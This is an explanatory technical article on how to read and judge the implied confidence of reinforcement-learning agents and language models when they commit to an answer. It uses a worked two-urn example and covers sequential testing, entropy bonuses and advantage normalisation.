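# Calibration of the probability a reinforcement-learning policy implies when it commits to an answer

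## An agent that gathers evidence and then answers

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for them, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In one common kind of task, the agent gets a question with two possible answers, A and B. It chooses how long to collect evidence, usually losing some reward for doing so, and then has to answer. If it answers "A", we can ask how confident it is in that answer and whether it should be more or less confident.

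The agent chooses its actions using probabilities, which may provide a numerical answer. Anyone with access to the numbers behind its final choice can convert them into a probability that A is true, then compare that probability with how often the agent is right. No single paper seems to describe the whole measurement. Its parts are spread across wartime statistics, reinforcement learning research and the literature on classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories.

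### The parts of the problem

The agent must name the hidden state, which is either A or B and stays fixed for the whole episode (one run of the task, from the first observation to the answer). The agent learns about the hidden state only through evidence, meaning signals whose probabilities differ depending on whether A or B is true. Anyone who knows those probabilities can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, to calculate the correct probability of A given what the agent has seen. This is the exact posterior, p.

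Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, compute the exact posterior, p, for agents that they train in simulated puzzles. In one puzzle, a red cylinder sits under one of four cups. The agent lifts two cups and finds no red cylinder, so p is one half for each of the two remaining cups. The simulator can calculate p at every step because it contains the rules that link the hidden answer to the evidence. Two agents that have seen the same signals have the same p, even if they used different rules to decide when to stop looking. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, shows that the stopping rule drops out of the calculation.

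The agent's policy determines what it does with the evidence. The policy is a trained function that turns the agent's history (everything it has seen and done so far) into probabilities over its next actions. In most current agents the policy is a neural network. The network gives each available action an unnormalised score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the logits are 2 for naming A, 0 for naming B and 1 for looking further, the probabilities are about 67%, 9% and 24%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

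OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory course page, compares a policy of this kind to a classifier over actions, since the two networks are built the same way. This similarity suggests that methods for classifiers might also work for policies. The comparison does not depend on a particular network architecture. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) analyses training at the level of logits so that its results hold for both linear models and deep networks.

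A commit action names A or B and ends the episode. The stopping rule is the part of the policy that determines whether the agent commits or gathers more evidence. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. For example, about 80% of the cases to which a calibrated forecaster gives 0.8 turn out true. Researchers often summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

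### When to stop looking

During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group, where they encountered a version of the problem of when to stop gathering evidence. Abraham Wald solved it. Statisticians had usually fixed the number of observations beforehand, but in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945, reprinted in 1992), Wald let the data determine the number.

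A statistician using Wald's sequential probability ratio test to choose between answers A and B sets two bounds in advance. After each observation, the statistician computes the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations so far are if A is true than if B is true. The statistician stops and answers A if the ratio reaches the upper bound, stops and answers B if it falls to the lower bound, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low or lower needs fewer observations on average, whichever answer is true.

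Wald's version starts from the error rates the statistician is willing to accept. Penalties are a more natural starting point for an agent that earns rewards. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) assigned penalties to wrong actions and to sampling, and derived explicit solutions for two actions when the sampling penalty is proportional to the number of observations.

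The reasoning is easiest to follow in a modern presentation, QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*. At each step, the decision-maker compares three expected losses. The expected loss from naming A is the probability of B times the loss from a wrong "A", and the expected loss from naming B is the probability of A times the loss from a wrong "B". The expected loss from drawing again is the cost of one draw plus the loss expected afterwards if the decision-maker acts as well as possible. Near p = 0 or p = 1, another draw is very unlikely to change the answer but still costs money, so it is better to stop. In the middle, it is better to draw again unless draws are too expensive. The best rule is therefore to keep drawing while p is between two bounds and to answer once it reaches either one. Because p rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises, these bounds correspond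 to bounds on the likelihood ratio, so the rule is again Wald's test. The bounds don't change with the number of draws, because money already spent can't be recovered and the expected future losses depend only on the current p.

*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presents a small version of this problem that researchers still use, called the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If only one action remains, opening a door is better than listening once the agent is more than 90% sure the tiger is behind the other one. A single noise makes it only 85% sure. Over the long run, the best plan is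 to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When listening is only 65% reliable, the necessary lead grows to five. By Bayes' rule, the first lead corresponds to a belief of 97% and the second to about 96%, so the agent needs nearly the same certainty in both cases but considerably more evidence to reach it in the second.

Opening a door does not end the tiger problem. The tiger moves to a random door and play continues. With two steps left, the best plan never opens a door, because doing so would leave the agent with one step and no idea where the tiger is. A task in which the answer ends the episode is better suited to studying confidence.

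Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Is Back*, trained deep-network agents on the tiger problem and found that most reached the best policy. Agents trained with perfect hearing encountered only two kinds of belief, complete ignorance and certainty, so their training rewards didn't determine where between the two they should switch from listening to opening a door. When these agents were tested with imperfect hearing, those trained with an extra mathematical constraint on how value varies with belief tended to do better than those trained without it.

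These agents received the exact posterior as an input and produced an estimated value for each action, rather than the probabilities a policy would produce. Kartik, Sabir and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Design for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Deep Learning*, also left the Bayesian updating to the environment. They measured confidence by the logarithm of the odds and fixed the number of queries beforehand, so there is no stopping decision to examine. They also tried a network that had to do the inference itself. It learned to infer the right hypothesis from the observations but failed to learn which queries to make.

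An agent that gets only the raw signals is harder for an observer to assess. Wald's statistician writes down the likelihood ratio, but a policy trained from raw signals may contain nothing that corresponds to p, and an observer can directly read only a few logits at the end.

### The two-urn task

A small invented example lets us compare such an agent with the right answer at every step. The figures that follow come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

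Urn A holds 70% red balls and 30% blue, and urn B holds the reverse. A fair coin flip determines which urn the agent faces. The agent draws a ball, looks at it, puts it back, and may draw again. Each draw favors the correct urn with probability 0.7 and reduces the agent's total reward by 0.05. At any time the agent can name an urn, which ends the episode with a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

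A red ball is 7/3 times as likely from urn A as from urn B, and a blue ball is 3/7 times as likely, so one of each cancels out. The odds of A therefore depend only on the lead, k, which is the number of red balls drawn minus the number of blue, and they equal (7/3)^k. An agent that has drawn seven red balls and five blue has as much reason to name A as an agent that has drawn two red balls and no blue.

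The best stopping rule is to answer when either urn leads by some fixed number of signals, k. QuantEcon's argument shows that the bounds do not move with time, and they sit at the same distance on either side because the two urns are equally likely and the two mistakes carry the same penalty. For any k, the agent always answers at the same p and is right with probability p. Each signal moves the lead one step towards the truth with probability 0.7 and one step away with probability 0.3, an average movement of 0.4 steps towards the truth. When the agent stops, the lead is k steps on the true side with probability p and k steps on the false side with probability 1 − p, which averages k(2p − 1) steps towards the truth. The average number of signals is therefore k(2p − 1)/0.4. The agent's average earnings are the average payoff from the answer, 2p − 1, minus the average cost of the signals.

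| Lead at which the agent stops | Odds for the favoured urn | Exact posterior p | Average number of signals | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.700 | 1.0 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.845 | 3.4 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.927 | 6.4 | 0.534 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 0.467 |

The best agent stops at a lead of 3 and is right 92.7% of the time. Comparing the values of answering and drawing again during an episode gives the same stopping rule. At a lead of 2, the agent should draw, because answering at once is worth 0.690 on average and continuing to a lead of 3 is worth 0.706. At a lead of 3, answering is worth 0.854 and drawing again only 0.809. As Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem suggests, this agent needs far fewer draws on average than one that fixes the number in advance. An agent that always drew the same number of balls and went with the majority would need 13 draws to be right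 at least 92.7% of the time, about twice the best agent's average of 6.4.

An agent that stops one step early, answering at a lead of 2, earns about 3% less reward than the best agent but is wrong 15.5% of the time, compared with 7.3%. The two agents would be hard to tell apart by reward alone.

A high error rate is also not a fault in itself. If each signal reduced the reward by 0.10, the best agent would stop at a lead of 2 and be right 84.5% of the time. If each signal reduced it by only 0.01, the best agent would wait for a lead of 5 and be right 98.6% of the time. A well-designed agent therefore answers with some doubt remaining, and the right amount of doubt depends on how much each signal reduces the reward. The agent is calibrated if its numbers reflect that doubt accurately. If an agent stops at a lead of 3 and its numbers imply a probability of 0.93, they are about right. If they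 imply 0.99, the agent is overconfident, even though its stopping rule is perfect and it names the better-supported urn every time.

### Why the confidence matters

People and automated systems use an agent's confidence to decide when to override it. They often have little else to go on, because users usually cannot check how the agent reached its answer, as Sin and colleagues point out. A typical arrangement is to accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person or to a slower, more reliable system.

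In the two-urn task, a miscalibrated probability can lead a reviewer to check too few answers or too many. Suppose the reviewer can pay a fee of 0.10 to look inside the urn and correct the agent's answer if it is wrong. Correcting a mistake changes the reward from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so looking is worth the fee when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. The best agent is wrong 7.3% of the time, so a look is worth 0.146 on average and the reviewer should pay for it. But if the agent's implied probability of being correct is 0.99, the reviewer will value a look at only 0.02 and accept every answer without looking. An agent that waits for a lead of 4 is wrong only 3.3% of the time and needs no review, but if its implied probability is 0.90, the reviewer will pay 0.10 each time for a look worth 0.065.

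Real agents can be much further from the best stopping rule than this. Before training them to wait, Sin and colleagues tested three vision-language models on a set of games with hidden answers. The models gave between 64% and 97% of their answers too early, when the exact posterior of the most probable answer was still below 0.95. A reviewer can catch these early answers if the agent's confidence is low when it has little evidence, but if its confidence is high regardless, they will pass the threshold.

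## Reading a probability from the commit logits

When an agent in the two-urn task names an urn, its network has just produced three logits: one for drawing again, one for naming A and one for naming B. The last two are enough to calculate the commit probability, q, which is the policy's probability of naming A given that it names A or B. This is the agent's implicit posterior, and an observer can compare it with the exact posterior, p. The procedure follows from the definition of softmax:

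1. Run the policy through an episode, with the settings it will have in use.
2. Find the step at which it commits.
3. Record the logits of the two commit actions at that step, z_A and z_B, as they stand before the program draws an action.
4. Compute q = sigmoid(z_A − z_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
5. Store q with the agent's answer and the true hidden state.

Under softmax, the probabilities of naming A and B are e^(z_A) and e^(z_B), each divided by the same sum over all actions. Dividing the probability of A by the total probability of committing cancels the sum and leaves e^(z_A)/(e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)), which equals sigmoid(z_A − z_B). The logit for drawing again drops out, and so would the logits of any other actions that do not name an urn.

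The commit probability q is always the probability of A, so the agent's confidence in its own answer is q if it names A and 1 − q if it names B.

### When to answer and what to answer

The earlier softmax example had logits of 1 for drawing again, 2 for naming A and 0 for naming B, which give probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The agent therefore commits with probability 0.755. Given that it commits, it names A with probability 0.665/0.755 = 0.881, which is also the sigmoid of 2, the difference between the logits for A and B.

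It is tempting to treat 0.665 as the agent's confidence in A, but that number also depends on how strongly the policy favours another draw. Here the two commit logits stay the same and only the logit for drawing again changes:

| Logit for drawing again | Probability of drawing again | Probability of naming A | Probability of naming B | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.881 |
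| 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.881 |
| −2 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.881 |
| Draw not allowed | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The penalty for a draw can affect the best agent's probability of naming an urn without changing the exact posterior. When urn A leads by 2, raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.10 takes the agent's probability of naming A from 0 to 1.

The raw probability of naming A is the probability that the policy commits at that step, multiplied by q, the probability that it names A if it commits. Sin and colleagues build this product into the teacher policy that scores their agents' actions during training. The teacher compares the value of the best answer with the value of the best further look to get a probability of answering, then divides that probability among the possible answers with a softmax. An ordinary policy with one softmax over all its actions contains the same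 two factors, and renormalising over the commit actions isolates q. But q can still differ from p, because training for reward can push the commit logits further apart than the evidence justifies.

### Choices that change the number

Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. The commit probability is then sigmoid((z_A − z_B)/T), so a logit difference of 2 gives 0.731 at a temperature of 2, 0.881 at 1 and 0.982 at 0.5. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a temperature of 0.7 to score some of a model's answers about its surroundings. At that temperature, the same logit difference would give 0.946.

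If the agent sampled its actions at a temperature of 1 during training, 1 is the natural default, because training adjusted the probabilities at that temperature. If the agent is deployed at another temperature, q at that temperature describes how often it would name A when it commits in that situation. Fitting a temperature afterwards to make confidence match accuracy gives a corrected probability, not the policy's own q.

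A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest logit, while a sampling agent picks an action at random according to the probabilities. The formula for q is the same for both, but they commit at different steps. If the probabilities are 0.40 for drawing again, 0.35 for naming A and 0.25 for naming B, the greedy agent draws again. The sampling agent commits 60% of the time, with a q of only 0.583.

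A sampling agent sometimes names the urn with the lower logit. When q is 0.881, about one answer in eight is B, and the agent's confidence in that answer is 0.119. An evaluator who always records the larger of q and 1 − q, as people often do for classifiers, would wrongly record 0.881 for these B answers.

Some environments forbid certain actions at certain times by applying a mask, which sets the probability of those actions to zero. Forbidding another draw, as a time limit would, leaves q unchanged (last row of the table), but forbidding one of the answers makes q exactly 0 or 1, whatever the evidence. Recording the logits before the mask is applied avoids that problem, though the logit of an action that was always forbidden in training means little. Answers forced by a time limit are also worth labeling separately, because the agent might have preferred to keep looking.

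Agents that receive one signal at a time often use a recurrent network, which stores its memory as a list of numbers and updates it after each signal. Some networks average over their past memories before they produce logits. *ICMAPE* (Hu, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) uses a learned weighted average, with a mask that excludes later steps. This averaging is part of the policy, so it does not change how q is calculated.

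Averaging the logits over the steps of an episode distorts the implied probability q. If an agent's logit difference equals the true log odds as the lead for A climbs from 0 to 3, it takes the values 0, 0.85, 1.69 and 2.54. The last value gives the correct q, 0.927, but the average of all four gives 0.781. Averaging across episodes can also mislead, because two histories with the same lead may leave different memories. If their logit differences are 0 and 4, the average of the two commit probabilities is 0.741, but the sigmoid of the average difference is 0.881. Keeping one q for each episode is safer.

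### Agents that answer through a separate network

Some networks have separate outputs, called heads, for stopping and answering. The stop head gives the probability of committing, and the answer head gives the probabilities of A and B. The answer head's probability of A is already q, so it needs no renormalising.

In other designs, the policy does not choose the answer. In *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train one network to estimate the values of stopping and continuing, and another to infer the answer. The value of stopping shows whether the agent should answer now, but not which answer it favours.

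Hu and colleagues' system, ICMAPE, also has a separate inference network. In one of their tasks, five players try three slot-machine arms to find out how many players each arm can serve at once. Each capacity is between 1 and 5, so there are 125 possible answers. A player's policy has one logit for each arm and one for stopping, but none for any answer. As soon as one player stops, the inference network uses all the players' observations to output the set of capacities to which it assigns the highest probability.

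Hu and colleagues train the inference network much like a classifier. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true capacities. On average, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the exact posterior. They then use the network's confidence as the players' reward for stopping, and penalise the players for each extra step.

Over 10,000 trajectories, the inference network had an expected calibration error of 0.0065. When Hu and colleagues sorted its predictions into ten groups by confidence, average confidence was within 0.02 of accuracy in every group. The network's calibration was excellent, but it learned from the correct answers, so these results are not evidence about the calibration of a policy that learned to answer from rewards.

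The figure also pools about 135,000 predictions from all time steps, of which at most 10,000, one per trajectory, can come from the moment of stopping. More than half of all the predictions are in the lowest-confidence group, where average confidence is 0.03 and the players have usually seen too little to identify the capacities. The two groups with the highest confidence are also well calibrated, but they may mix steps where the players stopped with steps where they continued. The error at the moment of stopping could therefore be larger than 0.0065.

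### Answers made of text

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. An answer token such as "yes" can serve as a commit action, and the preceding reasoning takes the place of drawing more balls. Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, calculate the probability of "yes" for yes-or-no questions about images by applying the sigmoid function to the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, also start from the difference between two answer logits.

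*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the raw probability of the answer token, without renormalising over the possible answers. The raw and renormalised values nearly agree when the possible answers take up almost all the probability. Otherwise the raw value is lower, because some of the probability goes to other tokens.

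Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited small language models and found that the choice of normalisation changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. On one difficult benchmark, two of their five main models had a total error below 0.149.

An answer can also have several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes", each with its own token. Zeng and colleagues use the highest logit among the spellings. Adding the probabilities of the spellings fits the definition of q better, because the model gives the same answer whichever one it writes. If "yes" and "Yes" both have a logit of 2 and "no" has a logit of 1, using the highest logit gives a q of 0.731, and adding the probabilities gives 0.845.

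The answer format also changes the probability. For one image question whose correct answer was yes, Zeng and colleagues kept the model and image the same and obtained a probability for "yes" of 0.442 from the lowercase tokens, 0.539 from the highest-scoring spellings and 0.725 when they labelled the options A and B. With the smallest model they tested, swapping the two labels changed 401 of 500 answers, so for many questions the letters affected the answer more than the images did.

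Kumaran and colleagues asked their models some questions twice, with the answer letters swapped, and averaged the two logit differences. If a model adds the same bonus, b, to the logit for A whatever A stands for, the difference is d + b in one order and d − b in the other, so the average is d, the difference without the bonus. Swapping cannot remove a preference for the answer itself, and one of their models still had a strong bias towards "yes".

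The probability of an answer longer than one token can be defined in several ways. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists the probability of a single token, the probability of the whole sequence and length-adjusted versions. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) recommends adding the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including an end-of-answer marker, and then applying softmax across the candidate answers.

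The end marker matters when one answer is the beginning of another. Suppose a model starts its answer with "2" 60% of the time, and then either stops or adds "0" and stops, with equal probability. The complete answers "2" and "20" each have a probability of 0.3, so q is 0.5. Using only the first token would give "2" a probability of 0.6. Averaging the log-probabilities per token would give "20" 55% and "2" 45%, only because "20" is longer. According to the manual, such an average is not the probability of any event. Yaldiz and colleagues use a simpler solution, giving each option a single letter, but this brings back the problem of letter preferences.

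A model's API may return only the most probable tokens. Okcu and colleagues renormalise over the answers that appear in the list, and record which answers are missing and how much probability they left out. A missing answer cannot be more probable than the last token on the list. If A has a probability of 0.9, B is missing and the last token has a probability of 0.001, the renormalised probability q is above 0.998.

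### Demanding an early answer

The procedure gives one probability per episode, when the agent commits. A forced readout gives additional probabilities by requiring an answer before the agent would otherwise commit. An observer can then follow q as evidence comes in, or compare two agents that have seen the same evidence but would stop at different times.

The observer can apply the formula at any step to a small agent like the one in the two-urn task, without interrupting it, because the agent's network produces both commit logits at every step and forbidding another draw would not change q.

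A language model that is still reasoning must be prompted to answer before its answer probabilities can be read. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes doing this after each reasoning step by adding a marker that ends the reasoning and then the opening words of an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut the reasoning short, ask for one of four letters and apply softmax to the letters' logits. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reads the answer probabilities after an empty reasoning section. Okcu and colleagues apply the technique to an agent moving through a grid. They interrupt its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and calculate probabilities for its four possible moves.

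Forced readouts are also useful when the final logits carry little information. Kumaran and colleagues found that a reasoning model's answer logits saturate once it has stated its answer, so the chosen answer gets a probability near 1 whatever the evidence. They therefore cut the reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer at that point. The model's accuracy did not differ significantly from its accuracy after the full reasoning.

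The main weakness of a forced readout is that the commit logits get little training in states where the policy almost never commits. In the standard method for training a softmax policy, the average gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability multiplied by how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average. If the agent names A with probability 0.0006 and B with probability 0.0004 in some state, the gradients on both commit logits are tiny, and rewards in that state barely affect the difference between them. Their values depend mostly on earlier training, when the agent may have committed more often, and on training in other states that share the same network weights.

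In the two-urn task, the best agent never answers at a lead of 1, so it would earn the same reward whether its q at that lead were 0.70, the exact posterior, or 0.99. A forced readout of 0.99 there would therefore not show that the agent is overconfident when it does answer. Recording the total probability of committing alongside q helps an observer find the states where this problem is likely.

Language models learn to answer questions from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, so their answer logits are less likely to be untrained. However, the inserted prompt can put them in a situation they would rarely reach by themselves. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why, in smaller models, forced answers did worse than classifiers they trained on the models' internal activity. One check is to force an answer at the end of the reasoning and compare it with the answer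 the model gives unprompted. In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, the two matched in all 1,276 decisions. That supports the readout at the end of the reasoning, but the same check can't be used midway, because the model hasn't yet given an unprompted answer.

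## What the commit probability encodes under different training objectives

The commit probability q is the probability that the policy names A when it names an urn. Whether q also matches p, the exact posterior probability that A is the true urn, depends on how the agent was trained. Training for correct answers alone pushes q towards 0 or 1, so it stops reflecting the strength of the evidence. Other objectives make q a fixed function of p, and a few make it equal to p.

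The comparison uses an agent in the two-urn task that always stops when one urn leads by 3. In this example that urn is A, so p = 0.927. Only the objective used to train the agent's commit logits varies. Because the agent always stops with the same amount of evidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is the distance between q and 0.927. The figures for this task are again calculated, not experimental results.

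### Training for reward alone

A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the expected reward is 2p − 1 = 0.854 for naming A and −0.854 for naming B. A greedy agent earns 0.854 on average whether q is 0.51 or 0.99, although the ECE is 0.417 in the first case and 0.063 in the second. Under greedy play, the expected reward therefore depends only on whether q is above 0.5.

Policies usually sample their actions during training, so q affects the reward. The average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which rises linearly with q up to q = 1. An agent with q equal to p would earn 0.729, 0.125 less than one that always names A. Training for reward therefore pushes q past p.

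Under the standard softmax gradient with learning rate η, each update widens the gap between the two commit logits by 4η(2p − 1)q(1 − q). When p is above 0.5, the gap grows with every update, but more slowly as q nears 1. If the two logits start equal and the learning rate is 0.1, q reaches 0.927 after about 50 updates, 0.99 after about 320 and 0.999 after about 3,000.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this pattern is general. The policy's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and it can't shrink faster. Their proof covers policies that store a separate logit for every action in every state, and it assumes exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples, so the policy approaches saturation more noisily.

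In this example q passes through the correct value at about the 50th update. Stopping training there would give perfect calibration at a lead of 3, but only by luck. If the agent had also been answering at a lead of 1, the same number of updates would have taken q there to 0.84, although p is only 0.70. The gradient that Mei and colleagues derive also scales with how often the policy visits a state, so q lags in rarely visited states. Partway through training, q therefore depends on the evidence, how long training has run and how often the policy visits the state.

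The starting policy also affects how long training takes. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From one starting policy, the probabilities were close to the best policy after 100 updates. From a slightly different one, the second-best action became dominant, and the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The two-urn agent faces a similar choice at a lead of 3, where naming A is worth only slightly more than drawing again and naming B is worth far less. While a policy is stuck on drawing, it rarely names either urn, so q barely changes.

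Once q has saturated, the agent's confidence in every answer is close to 1, so all its answers fall into a single confidence group. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 1 minus the accuracy, so the ECE equals the error rate. This is 0.073 for this agent and would be 0.155 for a saturated agent that stops at a lead of 2. Comparing the ECEs of two saturated agents only shows which makes more mistakes.

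### Adding an entropy bonus

Many training methods add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The bonus is the entropy multiplied by a weight, τ (tau), also called the temperature. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where an action's value is its expected reward plus the rewards and entropy bonuses expected afterwards. As τ approaches 0, the policy approaches one that always takes the best action.

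A commit action ends the episode, so its value is just its average payoff. Suppose a right answer earns R and a wrong one loses L. Naming A is worth pR − (1 − p)L, and naming B is worth (1 − p)R − pL. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by τ gives the difference between the logits:

z_A − z_B = (2p − 1)(R + L)/τ

This logit difference is linear in p, but q equals p only if the difference equals the log odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)). The log odds grow without limit as evidence accumulates, while the logit difference can't exceed (R + L)/τ. In the two-urn task R + L is 2, so with τ = 1 the agent's q can't exceed 0.881, however many red balls it draws.

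| Lead for A | Exact posterior p | Log odds of A | Logit difference at τ = 1 | q at τ = 1 | q at τ = 0.672 | q at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 1.69 | 1.38 | 0.799 | 0.886 | above 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 2.54 | 1.71 | 0.847 | 0.927 | above 0.9999 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 3.39 | 1.87 | 0.866 | 0.942 | above 0.9999 |

At τ = 1 and a lead of 3, q is 0.847 and the agent is underconfident by 0.080. This calibration error is slightly larger than that of the saturated agent, which is overconfident by 0.073. At τ = 0.1, the agent is practically saturated.

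At τ = 0.672, q is exactly right at a lead of 3. An agent that always stopped there would have an ECE of zero, but its logits would be the wrong function of the evidence. It would be overconfident if forced to answer earlier and underconfident if forced to answer later. A well-chosen τ can therefore produce a low ECE at commitment even if the policy doesn't represent p correctly.

Saturation depends on the size of the payoffs relative to τ. In the tiger problem, the payoffs are +10 and −100, so R + L is 110. With τ = 1 and a belief of 97%, the logit difference is about 103. The same τ that keeps the two-urn agent underconfident would push the tiger agent's implied probability to nearly 1.

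The bonus also affects when the agent stops, so the comparison holds the stopping point fixed. Each extra step gives the agent another chance to collect the bonus, and in the two-urn task each draw reduces the reward by only 0.05. With τ = 1 and no time limit, the best policy would answer with about 3.5% probability at each step when neither urn leads, and at most 4.9% however large the lead.

Because the logit difference is a straight-line function of p, an observer can reverse it:

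p = 1/2 + τ(z_A − z_B)/(2(R + L))

At τ = 1 the logit difference is 1.708, which gives 0.5 + 1.708/4 = 0.927. At τ = 0.1 the difference is 17.08, and the formula again gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 17.08/4 = 0.927. But q looks like 1 at that temperature, which is a good reason to record the logits as well as the probabilities. The recovered p is the probability of A given what the network can distinguish. If it cannot distinguish leads of 2 and 3, the formula returns an average over the two.

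The formula also assumes that training has finished, which can take a long time when τ is small. Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus makes the policy approach its final form exponentially fast, but their bound on the speed depends on the probability of the least likely action. At τ = 0.1, the final probability of naming B is about 4 in 100 million. Starting from equal logits with a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 140,000 updates for the logit difference to reach 10, and the formula would then give p = 0.75.

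### How normalised advantages hide τ

An observer who knows the value of τ in the training settings may still not know its effective value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, updates the policy using each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. Many PPO programs subtract the mean advantage of each batch and divide by the standard deviation, σ. They usually add the entropy bonus separately, so it isn't divided by σ.

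Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) point out in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that rescaling the rewards can take the place of τ. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving τ. Dividing the advantages by σ therefore has the same effect as multiplying τ by σ, so the formula for p should use τσ as the temperature, although σ does not appear in the settings.

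Suppose a batch contains only the two-urn agent's answers at a lead of 3. The standard deviation of its rewards is 1 if it names urns at random and 0.52 if it always names the leading urn. With τ set to 1, training settles where σ = 0.694, the logit difference is 2.46 and q is 0.921. Without normalisation, q would have been 0.847. An observer who used τ = 1 in the formula would get p = 1.115, which is impossible for a probability. Using τσ instead gives 0.927. A real batch would also contain the draws, whose advantages would change σ.

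The divisor can also drift during training. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that the standard deviation of the advantages fell quickly and then levelled off in some environments, but rose gradually in others. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that advantages should shrink towards zero as a policy nears its best, and that normalising them prevents this. When they trained a language model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, the normalised advantages grew during training. Without normalisation, the advantages stayed small and the model did better on a separate test. If a policy has an entropy bonus, a shrinking σ lowers the effective temperature, so the commit logits keep moving apart.

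*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the claim that normalisation makes a suitable τ easier to find across environments. Normalisation does this by removing the scale of the rewards, but an observer needs that scale to recover p. Including σ in the training log would solve much of this problem.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and, in its usual form, divides their advantages by the standard deviation of their rewards, which can differ between prompts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that this division makes overconfident predictions of chance events look better than they are, so training favours them. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes the training of forecasting agents, shows more generally that the division can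 make the favoured probabilities more extreme, less extreme or shifted towards particular outcomes, depending on the policy and the possible outcomes. Both papers concern models that report a probability and are rewarded for its accuracy, so the division can cause miscalibration even when honest probabilities earn the highest expected reward.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far both mistakes have carried the same penalty. Suppose instead that wrongly naming A gives a reward of −9, while wrongly naming B still gives −1 and either right answer gives 1. The expected reward is now p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 for naming A and 1 − 2p for naming B. The two are equal at p = 10/12, or about 0.833, so q is 0.5 there even though A is five times as likely as B.

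When trained for reward alone, the agent names A only if p is above 0.833. When A leads by 1, p is 0.70, so the agent would name B with probability near 1 and be wrong 70% of the time. This is a good choice given the payoffs, but reading q as the agent's belief about the urn would be a mistake.

With an entropy bonus, the logit difference becomes (12p − 10)/τ. At τ = 1, when A leads by 3, the agent's confidence in A is q = 0.755. When B leads by 3, the evidence is just as strong, but the agent's confidence in B is 0.9999. An observer who knows all four payoffs can still recover p by multiplying the logit difference by τ, adding 10, and dividing by 12.

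Calculating calibration separately for answers A and B might reveal the asymmetry. Pooling them can let underconfidence in A partly cancel overconfidence in B within a confidence group.

### Guessing again without memory

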